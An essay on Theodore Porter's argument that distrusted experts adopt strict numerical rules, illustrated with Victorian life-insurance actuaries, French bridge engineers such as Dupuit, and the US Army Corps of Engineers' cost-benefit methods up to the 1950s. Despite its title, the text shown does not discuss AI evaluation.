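# Why distrusted experts adopt numerical standards, from cost-benefit analysis to AI evaluation

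## The claim that distrusted experts turn to numbers

Quantification means describing things with numbers and settling questions by calculation. Governments, courts and companies use it to make decisions that a trained person could otherwise make by judgment. American engineers have had to show that a flood-control dam's benefits exceed its costs before anyone could build it. Psychologists report whether a result passes a fixed test of statistical significance, and developers of artificial intelligence publish their systems' scores on fixed sets of tasks. In each case, somebody has decided in advance how to calculate the number.

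In *Trust in Numbers* (1995; new edition 2020), Theodore Porter, a historian of science at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that experts adopt strict numerical rules mainly because powerful outsiders do not take their word, rather than because the rules give better results. These outsiders have power over an expert group but lack its training, and they include legislators, funders, courts, rivals, journalists and customers. Experts who accept such rules lose discretion, the freedom to decide a case by judgment instead of by a stated rule. For example, an experienced engineer knows things about a valley that no formula includes, but she can't act on them if she has to follow the formula.

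The claim is narrower than the book's title might suggest. It concerns numerical rules that experts must follow even when the answer is unwelcome, and many numbers in public life don't bind anyone in this way. *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), Christianity Today's review of the book, opens with a speech in which Kenneth Clarke, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, said that output was nearly 7 per cent above its level before the recession and that unemployment had fallen by over three-quarters of a million. Clarke chose those figures and could choose others the following year.

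### How a rule takes hold

In Porter's account, specialists at first settle matters internally, often with much informal bargaining with politicians or clients. Then someone with power gains a reason to object, perhaps because more money is at stake than before or a rival wants the work. The specialists can no longer end the discussion by saying they have weighed everything properly, because the objectors cannot check this and suspect favouritism. So the specialists reply that their decisions follow from a calculation, and they make the calculation public.

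That reply may get the specialists through the first dispute, but once the standard is public, opponents can take it into a hearing or a courtroom and ask why the specialists departed from it, or where a figure came from. To answer each challenge, the specialists have to spell out another step they had left to judgment. Makeshift arithmetic turns into a written method, and some years later people hold it up as a model of rational planning. Porter told the history of American cost-benefit analysis this way in a later essay, also called *Trust in Numbers*, and said that the state engineers who first developed the method had adopted it reluctantly. He summed up his subject as "not so much one of spontaneous trust as of ineluctable distrust".

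*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes a similar experience among American accountants in the 1920s and 1930s. Leading members of the profession argued that figures alone never give investors enough information and often mislead them. They called accountancy an art of interpretation and said the public would do better to rely on professional judgment. Government regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence in company accounts. The accountants largely lost, and had to set up their own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, from dictating everything to them. The audited statements that reached shareholders generally left out whether the auditor thought the firm was sound, which an investor might want to know most. Distrust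 was only part of the reason, since an auditor can hardly announce that a client is close to bankruptcy, and one who vouches for a firm that then fails invites lawsuits.

Porter draws an unusual definition of an elite from this episode, as the people who have the right to exercise discretion over matters of public interest. The accountants were weak by that definition, however many numbers they produced. Critics of cost-benefit analysis often complain that economists have used it to take over political decisions. Porter partly agrees, since economists do have influence, but he thinks they keep it only as long as they seem to add nothing of their own. He calls this "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". He does not think rules ever remove judgment entirely, because accountants make many unnoticed decisions in work that looks routine, and somebody has to decide when a rule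 has been broken.

### Two kinds of objectivity

Mechanical objectivity means following explicit rules that leave no room for personal judgment. Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison used the word "mechanical" in *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) for the ideal of an observer who does not intervene, which they traced through scientific atlases of the later nineteenth century. Porter's more familiar example is the income tax return. If a tax authority published a few guidelines and asked people to contribute a fair share, they would dwell on their hardships or on all they had already done for society. If wise officials set each person's bill instead, they might do better than the rules, but their decisions would vary from place to place and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So the state writes a detailed code, tax accountants search it for loopholes, and the authority adds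 volumes of regulations to close them.

The advantage of the tax code is that a taxpayer and an official who have no reason to trust each other can both work out the tax owed, even though nobody has discovered a formula for a just tax bill.

Disciplinary objectivity is the agreement of trained specialists who trust one another. A patient relies on it when a second radiologist reads a scan and confirms the first one's diagnosis. Neither doctor could write down everything that led to the diagnosis, but they learned to read scans in the same way, so their agreement is some evidence that it is right. In *Rethinking Objectivity*, Allan Megill distinguishes disciplinary objectivity from procedural, dialectical and absolute objectivity, the last of which is a "God's eye view" of the world. According to Csiszar, ideas of objectivity as a property of groups have been just as prominent since the later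 nineteenth century, but historians have paid them far less attention.

Many mechanical rules also depend on commensuration, which means converting different qualities into a common unit so that people can compare them. A school does this when it averages a pupil's marks in chemistry, French and painting into a single grade. Cost-benefit analysis does it by adding the dollar value of prevented floods to the dollar value of irrigated crops. The arithmetic is mechanical, but someone must first judge how much the painting should count, and a reader of the final grade will not see that judgment.

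### Why physicists need fewer rules

*In Numbers We Trust* (1997), Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's book, describes the last chapter's account of high-energy physicists, who study subatomic particles with large accelerators. These physicists rely first on a detailed, personal assessment of one another's reliability, and only second on the usual guarantees of refereed publication and quantitative technique. This suggests that strict quantitative rules are not simply the mark of a mature science, since physicists would then be expected to insist on them most. Their work still requires highly disciplined measurement, which technical staff of lower standing carry out.

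Porter's explanation is that unwritten knowledge works best inside tightly knit groups. A physicist who knows a colleague's record has less need for a rule to judge whether the result is believable, and few people outside the field can challenge either of them. Explicit public rules suit larger audiences, whose members do not know each other. Experiments in the field have since grown to more than 2,000 researchers from over 100 institutions, and the physicists have added formal arrangements for management and credit to the informal ones. This is roughly what Porter's explanation predicts for a community too large for everyone to know each other.

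He compares weak disciplines to "societies of strangers", and psychology is his main example. Inferential statistics, the methods for deciding what conclusions data can support, entered psychology especially through parapsychology and educational psychology. Parapsychology's claims were so suspect that it needed any evidence of objectivity it could get. In educational psychology, standard tests helped principals assert authority over teachers and gave schools an answer to parents who thought their child deserved promotion. A manual of the American Psychological Association later told researchers to treat a significance test like a tax return and claim only what they were entitled to. The book's chapter *Objectivity and the Politics of Disciplines* finds the same combination in medicine, an internally weak discipline under pressure from outside regulators.

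The way psychologists and sociologists taught statistics seems particularly favourable to Porter's argument, though it has another possible explanation. Statisticians never agreed on a single method, and Ronald Fisher's approach to testing competed, often bitterly, with that of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Yet psychologists and sociologists wrote textbooks that presented a composite of views simply as "statistics" and taught students that any departure from the protocol was sloppy or dishonest. Ignoring the dispute makes more sense if researchers wanted a procedure that nobody could accuse them of bending than if they wanted the best available method. But Porter also says that many of these researchers did not know much mathematics, so they may have blended the two approaches because they could not follow the dispute, not because they were worried about outsiders.

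He extends the contrast from disciplines to governments. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that states with a hereditary aristocracy hardly need statistics, because its members grow up learning to govern. Le Play thought statistics might help the inexperienced people who could now reach high office, but were a poor substitute for deep understanding. The United States had no such class to defer to. UCLA's page *Theodore Porter* describes the ethic of systematic calculation as a response to a political culture that distrusts elites and even, in a way, experts.

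### Other reasons why numbers spread

The simplest rival explanation is that numbers spread because they work. Counting reveals patterns that no individual practitioner could see, and a common procedure lets people in different places compare results. Porter accepts much of this. He says that psychologists and sociologists had sound scientific reasons to use statistics, since they studied populations, and that accountants would use numbers whether or not anyone distrusted them. He also accepts that rules can be fairer than discretion. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, he considered a welfare office where a few officials hand out benefits according to their own sense of need. The officials may favour people close to them without any ill will, and applicants who seem different would do especially badly.

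Some numerical standards can be explained without distrust. Nineteenth-century scientists argued fiercely about the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, but according to Porter most scientific organisations in such debates wanted their results to be intelligible to all scientists. National industries also had a stake in the outcome. Usefulness will always be part of the explanation, so Porter's claim about distrust is needed only where experts accepted more rigidity than usefulness required.

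A second explanation is that managers and states introduce numbers because they want control. Nikolas Rose and Peter Miller wrote of "government at a distance", in which a central office collects figures about places and people it does not know at first hand and uses the figures to direct them. Porter's own material partly supports this explanation, since school tests and drug trials strengthened administrators against teachers and doctors. The two explanations are hard to distinguish because a legislature that distrusts an agency generally also wants to control it, but knowing who proposed the rule helps. Control is the better explanation when a superior designs a measure and imposes it on subordinates whose judgment was never in dispute, while distrust is the better explanation when experts propose a rule themselves, hoping to keep other people out of their decisions.

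Porter told Florin that quantitative methods emerged "never simply by imitating science". Accountants and economists developed them to solve their own problems, although they also wanted the dignity of science and thought it consisted in uniform, rigorous calculation. This account differs from perhaps the most common explanation, which is that weaker fields copy prestigious ones, so economists and psychologists calculate because physicists do. The order of events supports Porter, since social and biological researchers adopted inferential statistics before physicists did.

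Karl Pearson, the English mathematician who founded modern statistics as a discipline, complicates this claim. In 1996 Porter stressed Pearson's demand that scientists eliminate themselves from their judgments, a philosophy that American social scientists were the most receptive to. After writing a biography of Pearson, Porter told Florin that Pearson saw even calculation as a professional art and wanted statisticians to have wide education and experience. If that is right, mechanical statistics owed a lot to its users, who needed it more than Pearson did.

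In *Calculated Values*, as John Handel describes it, William Deringer argues that elaborate calculation developed in England between 1688 and 1720 as a form of political argument, used to attack opponents. This resembles the later stages of Porter's sequence, when critics use an agency's own standard against it, but it fits the beginning poorly, because the calculators were not defending anyone's discretion.

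### What the reviewers made of it

By 1999 the book had received more than forty reviews. Rob Hagendijk, who examined its reception in the journal *Social Studies of Science*, found that many reviewers liked it and some despised it. The sociologist Trevor Pinch, one of the friendlier reviewers, thought the most important part was Porter's argument against the idea that the more mathematical a science is, the more prestige it has. Porter challenged this idea by comparing how different sciences use mathematics.

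Ravetz foresaw a more hostile reading of Porter's book as another attempt to "demystify" numbers and so weaken public faith in science. He thought the historical cases protected it from this charge, since they show a wide range of motives and of success. But he was more worried than Porter about bad numbers. He wrote that when analysts conceal how uncertain their inputs are, the results become meaningless and people believe them merely because they are numbers. His example was the calculations behind the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme. Porter's thesis is limited in this respect, since explaining why people adopted a number does not show whether the number is any good.

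Ravetz did not favor unchecked discretion either. He connected Britain's closed, informal style of regulation with the "mad cow" epidemic, in which a complacent government did not even create a database of affected cattle and herds.

Hagendijk highlighted the comparisons on which the argument rests. Victorian actuaries in Britain resisted pressure to make their criteria explicit, while American accountants in the following century gave in to similar pressure. French state engineers also resisted, which Porter attributes to their position as a professional elite inside a centralised state. Pressure alone therefore predicts very little, and the claim must also consider how secure the experts were. The argument becomes circular if the only evidence that a profession was weak is that it accepted a rule. Independent evidence of the experts' security is needed, such as their legal powers, their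 recruitment or their place in the state.

### Four signs to look for

Porter's claim implies at least four things that a historian, or anyone with the documents, can check in a particular case.

1. The standard follows an attack. Identifiable outsiders challenge the experts' judgment and the rule appears afterwards, as a reply. General suspicion is too vague to count, since almost every profession has critics at almost any time.
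2. The experts accept the standard reluctantly. They defend their discretion first, or go on using it quietly. Public statements are poor evidence of this, because experts who need to look impartial will praise the rule whatever they think of it. Private letters and earlier habits are better.
3. Secure experts avoid it. Groups that do comparable work from a stronger position keep their judgment.
4. Outsiders then use the standard against its makers, by quoting it in hearings, lawsuits or the press. Experts may also learn to work to the number (sociologists call such changes in behaviour reactivity), but they could do that whatever the origin of the rule.

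The first two signs matter most for distinguishing distrust from usefulness and imitation as reasons for adopting numbers. The fourth is weaker evidence than it looks, because opponents will use any published number that suits them, including one that experts adopted for scientific reasons.

A clear counterexample to Porter's claim would be a secure profession, under no particular attack, that willingly adopted a strict formula because trials had shown that it outperformed its members' judgment. A weak and heavily criticised group that kept its discretion for decades would also be hard to explain. If experts were already applying a rule strictly before anyone objected to their decisions, distrust cannot have produced it. Since Porter's claim is about what often happens, a single case would not refute it. The claim would fail if, in most cases, experts adopted the strict rule after evidence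 that it worked better, and outside critics appeared only later.

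## Victorian actuaries and French state engineers, 1840s to 1900s

British life-insurance actuaries and French state engineers calculated for a living, but in the middle of the nineteenth century neither group wanted a formula to bind its decisions. This suggests that skill with numbers does not by itself lead experts to adopt strict numerical rules. The French engineers fit Porter's account of secure experts well. The actuaries fit it less well, partly because Parliament mostly distrusted people other than the actuaries.

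### Parliament and the life offices

Victorian life-insurance companies, known as life offices, collected premiums from a customer for decades and paid out a sum when he died. In 1853 James Wilson, a Treasury minister and the founder of *The Economist*, asked the House of Commons for a select committee on these companies. *Assurance Associations*, Hansard's official record of the debate, gives his reasons and quotes him calling the business "a sacred trust for the future". The offices took about £5 million a year in premiums, nearly as much as the income tax raised. A customer who lost confidence in a bank could close his account, but someone who had paid a life office for years could hardly change his policy.

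Many offices did not deserve that trust. A handful of men with no money announced a company with £1 million in capital and took more than £200,000 from the public in about four years. Parliament responded in 1844 with a general company law that required offices to register and file an annual balance sheet. Over the next nine years, promoters projected 335 new offices and founded 149, of which only 59 were still in business. According to the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004), scandals of this kind apparently influenced Charles Dickens, who invented the Anglo-Bengalee Disinterested Loan and Life Assurance Company for *Martin Chuzzlewit*.

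The balance sheets did little good. Wilson believed that no member of the House, and no actuary outside it, could tell an office's condition from them. Thomas Chambers, who opposed the inquiry, said they listed only receipts and expenditure, whereas a useful account would value all the office's assets and liabilities. Joseph Hume thought even that would not help, since a rogue could produce as fair a balance sheet as anyone. An obvious remedy was a standard account, in which every office calculated its liabilities by the same method so that an official or a customer could compare the results.

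### What the actuary's discretion was worth

The liabilities are the hard part of such an account. Insuring a man costs more each year as he ages, but offices charged the same premium throughout. Frederick Hendriks, an actuary at the Globe Insurance Company, explained in *On the First Parliamentary Committee on Insurance* (1854) that each payment therefore includes some money for later years, which the office has to set aside, possibly for eighty years or more. The amount an office must hold, called the reserve, equals the present value of future claims minus the present value of the premiums still to come.

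Suppose a customer with a £100 policy pays £2 a year, and the actuary expects him to live another 20 years. If the office's investments earn 3 per cent, it needs £55.37 today in order to have £100 when he dies. His twenty remaining premiums, starting now, are worth £30.65 today. The reserve is the difference, £24.72. If the actuary assumes 4 per cent instead, the reserve falls to £17.37. The table applies the same sums to an office with 10,000 such customers and £150,000 in hand. (A real valuation weighs each possible year of death by its probability, but the assumptions affect it in the same way.)

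| Assumed years of life left | Assumed interest | Reserve per policy | Reserve for 10,000 policies | Position of the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | £24.72 | £247,200 | £97,200 short |
| 20 | 4% | £17.37 | £173,700 | £23,700 short |
| 25 | 3% | £11.89 | £118,900 | £31,100 surplus |
| 25 | 4% | £5.02 | £50,200 | £99,800 surplus |

So an actuary could make the same office look flourishing instead of bankrupt by changing only the assumptions. The range of assumptions is realistic. Two well-known mortality tables, the Northampton and the Carlisle, gave a person of 40 about 23 and nearly 28 more years of life, respectively. Hendriks put the average return on offices' capital at 4 per cent and said that government securities paid about one per cent less.

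The Spectator later told its readers that several supposedly true mortality tables differed appreciably, and that perhaps only two deserved confidence. It added that an office could also err on the safe side, since a table that requires too large a fund may, "by a kind of blunder", make the office extraordinarily prosperous.

### The actuaries' answer

The committee asked actuaries how the government could tell whether an office was sound. Surfing Complexity, a blog that quotes from Porter's chapter on the hearings, reports that experienced men from reputable companies said the matter depended on judgment and discretion, and no objective procedure could settle it. They warned that uniform rules of calculation might produce "uniform errors". The objection is serious because an office that insures country clergymen needs a different table from one that insures publicans, and if the state's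 table were too optimistic, every office that relied on it would run short of money at the same time. Charles Ansell had told an earlier committee that the post of government actuary would probably go to a brilliant mathematician just out of university, who would have no idea whether a premium was adequate.

The witnesses offered the committee their own reliability instead of a rule. Asked about the accuracy of financial reports, Samuel Ingall replied that the best security was "the character of the parties giving them". William Farr, the statistician, assured the members that "actuaries are gentlemen". According to Ravetz in Issues in Science and Technology, the profession also argued that too much openness would alarm the public needlessly and that private understandings would regulate the business better.

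That was a poor answer to the frauds, whose victims had also trusted gentlemanly-looking directors. People could also sometimes spot a bad office without an actuary. Wilson cited twenty-five offices that had received £462,032 in premiums the previous year and spent £375,300 of it, or 81 per cent, on management. But this ratio could make an honest new office look terrible for years. Hendriks quoted an estimate that a respectable office could scarcely run on less than £3,000 a year, so it needed £30,000 in premiums before its costs fell to a tenth of its income.

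The committee reported in August 1853. It recommended a separate law for insurance and proposed that each new office have at least £10,000 of paid-up capital, invested in government securities. The Spectator's *The Third Period of Assurance* praised the inquiry for its "sterling fairness". The actuaries were pleased too. Their journal reprinted the document as *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, with an introduction pointing out that the recommendations closely matched resolutions the Institute of Actuaries had adopted that April.

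Hendriks, however, wanted a stricter capital requirement. He complained that the same £10,000 might back £100,000 of insurance or £10 million, and suggested a sliding scale. His proposal suggests that actuaries did not simply dislike rules. By his own estimate, shareholder-owned offices founded before 1844 had more than £100,000 of paid-up capital on average, while newer ones had less than £10,000. Hendriks's office, the Globe, was one of the older ones. A capital requirement would mainly have troubled its new competitors, while a compulsory valuation method would have constrained Hendriks as well.

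The hearings are weaker evidence for Porter than they first appear. Wilson told the House that the great bulk of respectable offices were solvent and prosperous, so he was hardly attacking the judgment of the men who ran them. Another member, Sotheron, believed that the actuaries and managers of some of the most respectable offices wanted an investigation. Parliament also had its own reason to hold back, because Sotheron feared that if it interfered with the offices it would seem to guarantee their customers' money. Several members thought the 1844 law had already had this effect by making dubious companies look officially approved. Actuaries may have kept their discretion because politicians did not want responsibility for the offices.

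Not everyone in the profession wanted secrecy. Thomas Rowe Edmonds, a reforming actuary, pressed for publication of the data behind the mortality tables and met resistance. Alborn (1994), in *A Calculating Profession*, describes how actuaries as a group allied themselves with men of science in the 1820s but gradually came to feel that they had to keep their distance from some scientific values. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that professions adopt numerical rules to look scientific, since actuaries already had the science and were distancing themselves from part of it.

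The Albert Life Assurance Company collapsed in 1869. Parliament responded in 1870 with a law that required new offices to deposit £20,000 and all offices to publish accounts in a set form. All offices also had to have an actuary value their policies at regular intervals and to disclose the mortality table and interest rate he had used. Outsiders could now see and criticise these assumptions, but the actuary still chose them. Actuaries kept this discretion even after a scandal at an established office, which supports Porter better than anything said in 1853.

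### Dupuit's bridge

The French state had its own experts in the Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, the corps of bridges and roads, which dated from 1716. It planned the country's roads, bridges and canals, and later much of its railway network. Its recruits had won places at the École Polytechnique by competitive examination, graduated high in their class and then trained at the corps's own school. They could then expect a lifelong career in which more senior engineers reviewed their work and influenced their promotion. These facts are evidence that the engineers' position was secure, whether or not they accepted a formula.

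In 1844 one of these engineers, Jules Dupuit, published *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* in the corps's journal. He argued that a bridge or canal is worth, to each person who uses it, the highest toll that person would pay rather than go without it. The toll charged does not measure this value, because many people would have paid more.

Suppose 1,000 people a day cross a footbridge when it is free, and each extra centime of toll deters 200 of them. The 200 who stop crossing when the toll rises from zero to one centime must value the crossing at between zero and one centime, or half a centime on average. The next 200 value it at one and a half centimes on average, and so on up to four and a half for the last 200. The total for all five groups is 2,500 centimes, so the free bridge is worth 25 francs a day.

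| Toll (centimes) | Crossings a day | Toll receipts (francs) | Benefit left to users (francs) | Benefit lost (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 800 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | 600 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 400 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 200 | 8 | 1 | 16 |

The loss falls on people who stay at home, although letting them cross would have cost nothing. Doubling the toll from one centime to two quadruples this loss, and Dupuit showed that the loss generally grows with the square of the toll. Suppose interest and upkeep cost 15 francs a day. No toll can raise that much, since receipts peak at 12.50 francs with a toll of two and a half centimes. A private company would refuse to build the bridge, yet it is worth 10 francs a day more to the public than it costs.

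Dupuit was correcting Claude-Louis Navier, an older and more famous member of the corps, who had measured the benefit of a new route by multiplying the saving on each journey by all the traffic that would use it. If a free bridge carrying 1,000 people a day replaced a ferry that had carried 200 at 4 centimes each, Navier would credit the bridge with 4 centimes for every crossing, or 40 francs a day. But the other 800 people had not thought the crossing worth 4 centimes, or they would have taken the ferry. Counting only what the crossing is worth to each of them reduces the total gain to 24 francs.

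### Why the corps could set the sum aside

Dupuit's measure did not become a test that every project had to pass. One reason is that an engineer cannot observe how many people would use a bridge at tolls nobody has charged. This can't be the whole explanation, because American engineers later published precise ratios of benefits to costs from data with many gaps. Members of the corps also disagreed about the theory. Louis Bordas, another engineer, attacked Dupuit's definition of utility in the same journal in 1847, and Dupuit replied two years later. They were arguing before colleagues with the same training, and no outsider was looking to use the winning definition against the loser.

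In France, the procedure for approving a project mattered more than any calculation. Local engineers drew up plans, a council of senior engineers in Paris examined them, and after a public inquiry the government or the legislature formally declared the work to be of "public utility". This was an official decision, and no calculated figure settled it. The council could weigh estimates of traffic and cost against the needs of the army or the wish to connect a remote district to the capital.

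Politicians could use this freedom too. In 1879 the legislature approved nearly 9,000 kilometres of new railway under a plan named after the minister Charles de Freycinet, though many of the lines were unlikely to cover their costs. During the 1890s the engineers Armand Considère and Clément Colson were still debating in print how much a local line benefited its region beyond the fares it collected.

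Surfing Complexity takes the opposite view of the French case, grouping these engineers with the US Army Corps of Engineers as experts under too much political pressure for anyone to defer to them. There was certainly pressure, since French deputies fought hard over railway routes. But winning a branch line for his district gave a deputy no power over the engineers' careers, and the engineers did not have to justify each recommendation by a fixed formula to keep their posts.

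A sceptic could argue that the structure of the French state explains all of this without a theory about trust. Since the Revolution, the law had barred ordinary courts from judging the acts of the administration. A landowner who opposed a canal had to complain to administrative bodies, and could not make an engineer explain in court why he had departed from Dupuit's method. A published formula was therefore much less dangerous to its authors.

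The British case counts against the simplest version of this objection. The Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science cites the view that centralised governments on the Continent eliminated private institutions after the French Revolution, while private bodies in Britain continued to develop in their own ways. The actuaries belonged to one such body and worked for companies under the common law. They kept their discretion under arrangements almost opposite to those that protected the French engineers, so experts can keep their discretion without a centralised state or the French kind of administrative law.

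Massachusetts further weakens the explanation based on legal tradition. It had inherited the common law, and its life companies used much the same mathematics as the British ones, but from 1858 state officials did their own valuations of the companies' policies, using a single mortality table and a 4 per cent interest rate. American actuaries had no professional society until 1889, forty-one years after the British founded theirs. Porter would predict stricter rules where experts were less organized, but Massachusetts also differed from Britain politically, and its legislature may simply have been more willing to supervise private business.

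State structure remains a good explanation of why the French engineers were secure. It competes with Porter's account only if it matters in some way other than by protecting experts from outsiders. The exclusion of the ordinary courts does not compete with that account, because it worked by keeping opponents away from the engineers.

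## Cost-benefit analysis at the US Army Corps of Engineers, 1902 to 2000

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds harbours, levees and inland waterways for the federal government, had no such protection. Its officers were also an elite. Most had graduated near the top of their class at the military academy at West Point, which borrowed much of its teaching from the École Polytechnique. But Congress had to authorise each project and then fund it, and companies that stood to lose from a project could send their own experts to the hearings. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, the Corps replaced estimates that few people questioned with a written method that prescribed interest rates and time limits.

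### Estimates taken on trust

In 1902 Congress set up a Board of Engineers for Rivers and Harbors within the Corps to certify that projects were beneficial. The National Research Council's *Federal Water Resources Planning Objectives and Guidance* links the board to a campaign to reduce the number of projects chosen on political grounds, although Congress was reluctant to give up its power to choose projects. By the 1920s the board expected the benefits of any project it recommended to exceed the costs.

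Porter, in *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, writes that people early in the century usually accepted the Corps's estimates of benefits on its authority alone, so the Corps had little need to standardise its methods. An estimate that a levee would prevent $200,000 of damage a year was an expert opinion expressed in dollars.

After severe floods in the late 1920s and early 1930s, Congress made flood control a federal responsibility. The Flood Control Act of 1936 allowed the government to take part in a project if "the benefits to whomsoever they may accrue are in excess of the estimated costs". "To whomsoever" meant that a factory owner's savings counted even though the Treasury paid for the dam. The Act did not specify what counted as a benefit, how many years of benefits to include or what interest rate to use.

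The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) quotes Porter, who saw the Act as a heroic attempt by Congress to restrain "its own bad habits". The best known of these was trading votes for each other's dams. So the 1936 test arose largely from distrust of politicians, and the Corps's board had already been applying a similar test for years. Porter's claim therefore has to be about what happened next, when the engineers lost their freedom to decide how to compare benefits with costs, because this order of events counts against the idea that outsiders forced them to make the comparison in the first place.

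### Railroads, power companies and rival agencies

Porter dates the bitter controversy over the Corps's figures to about 1940. Railroads opposed canals that would take their freight, and electricity companies opposed federal dams that would sell cheap power. Both could challenge the arithmetic competently, because the benefits of a canal depended on what the railroads would otherwise charge, and the benefits of a dam depended on the cost of running a private power station.

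He considers the conflict with other government agencies even more important. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Department of the Interior, irrigated dry land in the West. The Department of Agriculture wanted to reduce floods by terracing farmland and planting vegetation upstream. All three agencies could have plans for the same river. On the Kings River in California, both the Corps and the Bureau wanted to build a dam that would hold back floods and store water for irrigation. Under reclamation law, farmers had to repay irrigation costs, and no owner could receive water for more than 160 acres, so large landowners preferred the Corps. Which agency should build the dam, and how much the landowners would pay, therefore depended partly on whether its benefits came mainly from flood control or from irrigation.

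The Bureau's engineers had much the same training as those at the Corps and could check its calculations. They also knew how much room those calculations left for choice, which probably made them more suspicious. This part of the history therefore doesn't quite fit the usual picture, in which experts face outsiders who cannot follow their work.

### What the Green Book tried to unify

In April 1946 a joint committee of the agencies appointed a subcommittee to find a method that everyone could accept. Its members came from the Corps, the Interior, Agriculture and Commerce departments, and the Federal Power Commission, which regulated hydroelectric dams. During the first year they met 28 times and their staff another 22, with about 6,600 hours of preparation. They searched the literature and found little of use, which supports Porter's (2007) argument in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality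 as Solution to a Political Problem* that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before it drew in economists. Dupuit's article on the utility of bridges was a century old by then, but no English translation appeared until 1952.

The subcommittee rejected a quick compromise in 1947 because it would have rested on a "preponderance of opinion only", which its members did not consider a sound basis for future practice. They wanted economic principles that no agency could dismiss as another agency's preference. The result was the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), soon known as the Green Book.

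The interest rate was one of the main things to settle. Most of a dam's costs come at the start, but its benefits arrive over decades, so analysts discount the benefits to their present value, as the actuaries did with future claims. A benefit of $5.5 million due in fifty years is worth $1.25 million today at 3 per cent, but $0.19 million at 7 per cent.

Suppose a dam costs $100 million and yields benefits of $5.5 million a year for 50 years. The present value of a yearly benefit B over n years, at a discount rate r, is B × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r. This gives $141.5 million at 3 per cent, $100.4 million at 5 per cent and $75.9 million at 7 per cent, for benefit-cost ratios of 1.42, 1.00 and 0.76. With the same forecast costs and benefits, the dam passes easily at 3 per cent, just breaks even at 5 per cent and fails at 7 per cent.

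The agencies already used different rates and disagreed about much else. An appendix to the Green Book calculates what each agency would charge per year for the same $100 investment, excluding running costs. The table applies those charges to the $100 million dam and treats the $5.5 million as net of running costs.

| Agency | Interest rate | Longest period counted | Yearly charge | Benefit-cost ratio |
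|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | 2% | No limit | $3.01 million | 1.83 |
| Department of the Interior | 2.5% | 100 years | $3.13 million | 1.76 |
| Corps of Engineers | 3% | 50 years | $4.15 million | 1.33 |
| Federal Power Commission | 2.5% | 50 years | $5.65 million | 0.97 |

The Corps's ratio is lower than 1.42 mainly because its charge includes the cost of replacing major equipment. The Power Commission would have turned down a dam that the Department of Agriculture thought worth nearly twice its cost. The Commission's charge was high mostly because it included $1.52 million a year for the insurance and local taxes a private owner would have paid. Without that amount, the Commission's ratio would also be 1.33.

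The agencies also disagreed about benefits. The Interior Department counted part of the wages, interest and trade that a project generated beyond the farm. Its estimates of power benefits were about two-thirds higher than those of the other agencies, but its estimates of flood damage prevented were only about half as large as theirs, because it used prices from 1939 to 1944. An agency trying only to make its projects look good would probably not have done that. The Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's subcommittee attributed the differences to legal requirements, differing objectives and the difficulty of measurement, which probably explain many of them.

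It recommended a rate of 2.5 per cent for federal investment, close to what the government paid on long-term bonds, and at least 4 per cent for private costs and for benefits that would arrive late. Analyses were to cover at most 100 years. The benefits of an irrigation project could include the value of the extra wheat minus the farmer's other costs of growing it, but not automatically the income of the miller and the baker, who would probably have processed somebody else's wheat without the project.

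Agencies had usually left deaths out of their dollar totals. The subcommittee suggested counting each life saved as worth at least the compensation payable for a worker killed during construction. The maximum payment ranged from $3,500 to $10,950 in the states and territories that set a lump-sum limit. The subcommittee's members acknowledged that this was an incomplete measure of what a life was worth, but they wanted a figure that would make the agencies' analyses more comparable. Porter would expect people trying to settle a dispute to put comparability first, though it also has a practical use, since Congress cannot choose sensibly between projects if their ratios mean different things.

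### Why the best ratio can be the wrong dam

The subcommittee did not want engineers to design each dam for the highest ratio. The next table shows three sizes of dam for one site. The large one is the $100 million dam discussed earlier, with benefits discounted at 3 per cent.

| Size | Cost | Benefits | Ratio | Benefits minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $20 million | $50 million | 2.50 | $30 million |
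| Medium | $50 million | $95 million | 1.90 | $45 million |
| Large | $100 million | $142 million | 1.42 | $42 million |

The small dam has the best ratio of benefits to costs, but building it would waste much of the site. Enlarging it to the medium size costs another $30 million and adds $45 million in benefits. Enlarging it again costs $50 million and adds only $47 million, so the second enlargement loses money, even though the large dam as a whole still passes the 1936 test comfortably. The right size is the one at which the last addition just pays for itself, because total benefits then exceed total costs by the most.

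The subcommittee recommended ranking projects by their ratio of benefits to costs, because two dams with the same net benefit would otherwise look equally good even if one cost several times as much. But choosing each dam's size by net benefit and then ranking the dams by ratio can go wrong when money is short. With $100 million to spend and five identical sites, the government would gain $150 million by building five small dams, but only $90 million by building two medium ones. An engineer who had first fixed each dam at its ideal size, which here is medium, would never consider the five small dams. The subcommittee left the size of the whole public works budget to higher levels of government.

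### A rule that tightened and loosened

The agencies' joint committee adopted the Green Book in May 1950 only as a basis for each agency to consider. In December 1952 the Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed spending for the president, made many of its procedures compulsory through a directive, Circular A-47. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Projects*, the Bureau would not approve Corps projects with a benefit-cost ratio below 1.0 during the 1950s. At this stage the wish for control explains as much as distrust does, since the agencies had written most of the method themselves and the Bureau used its power over their budgets to make it binding.

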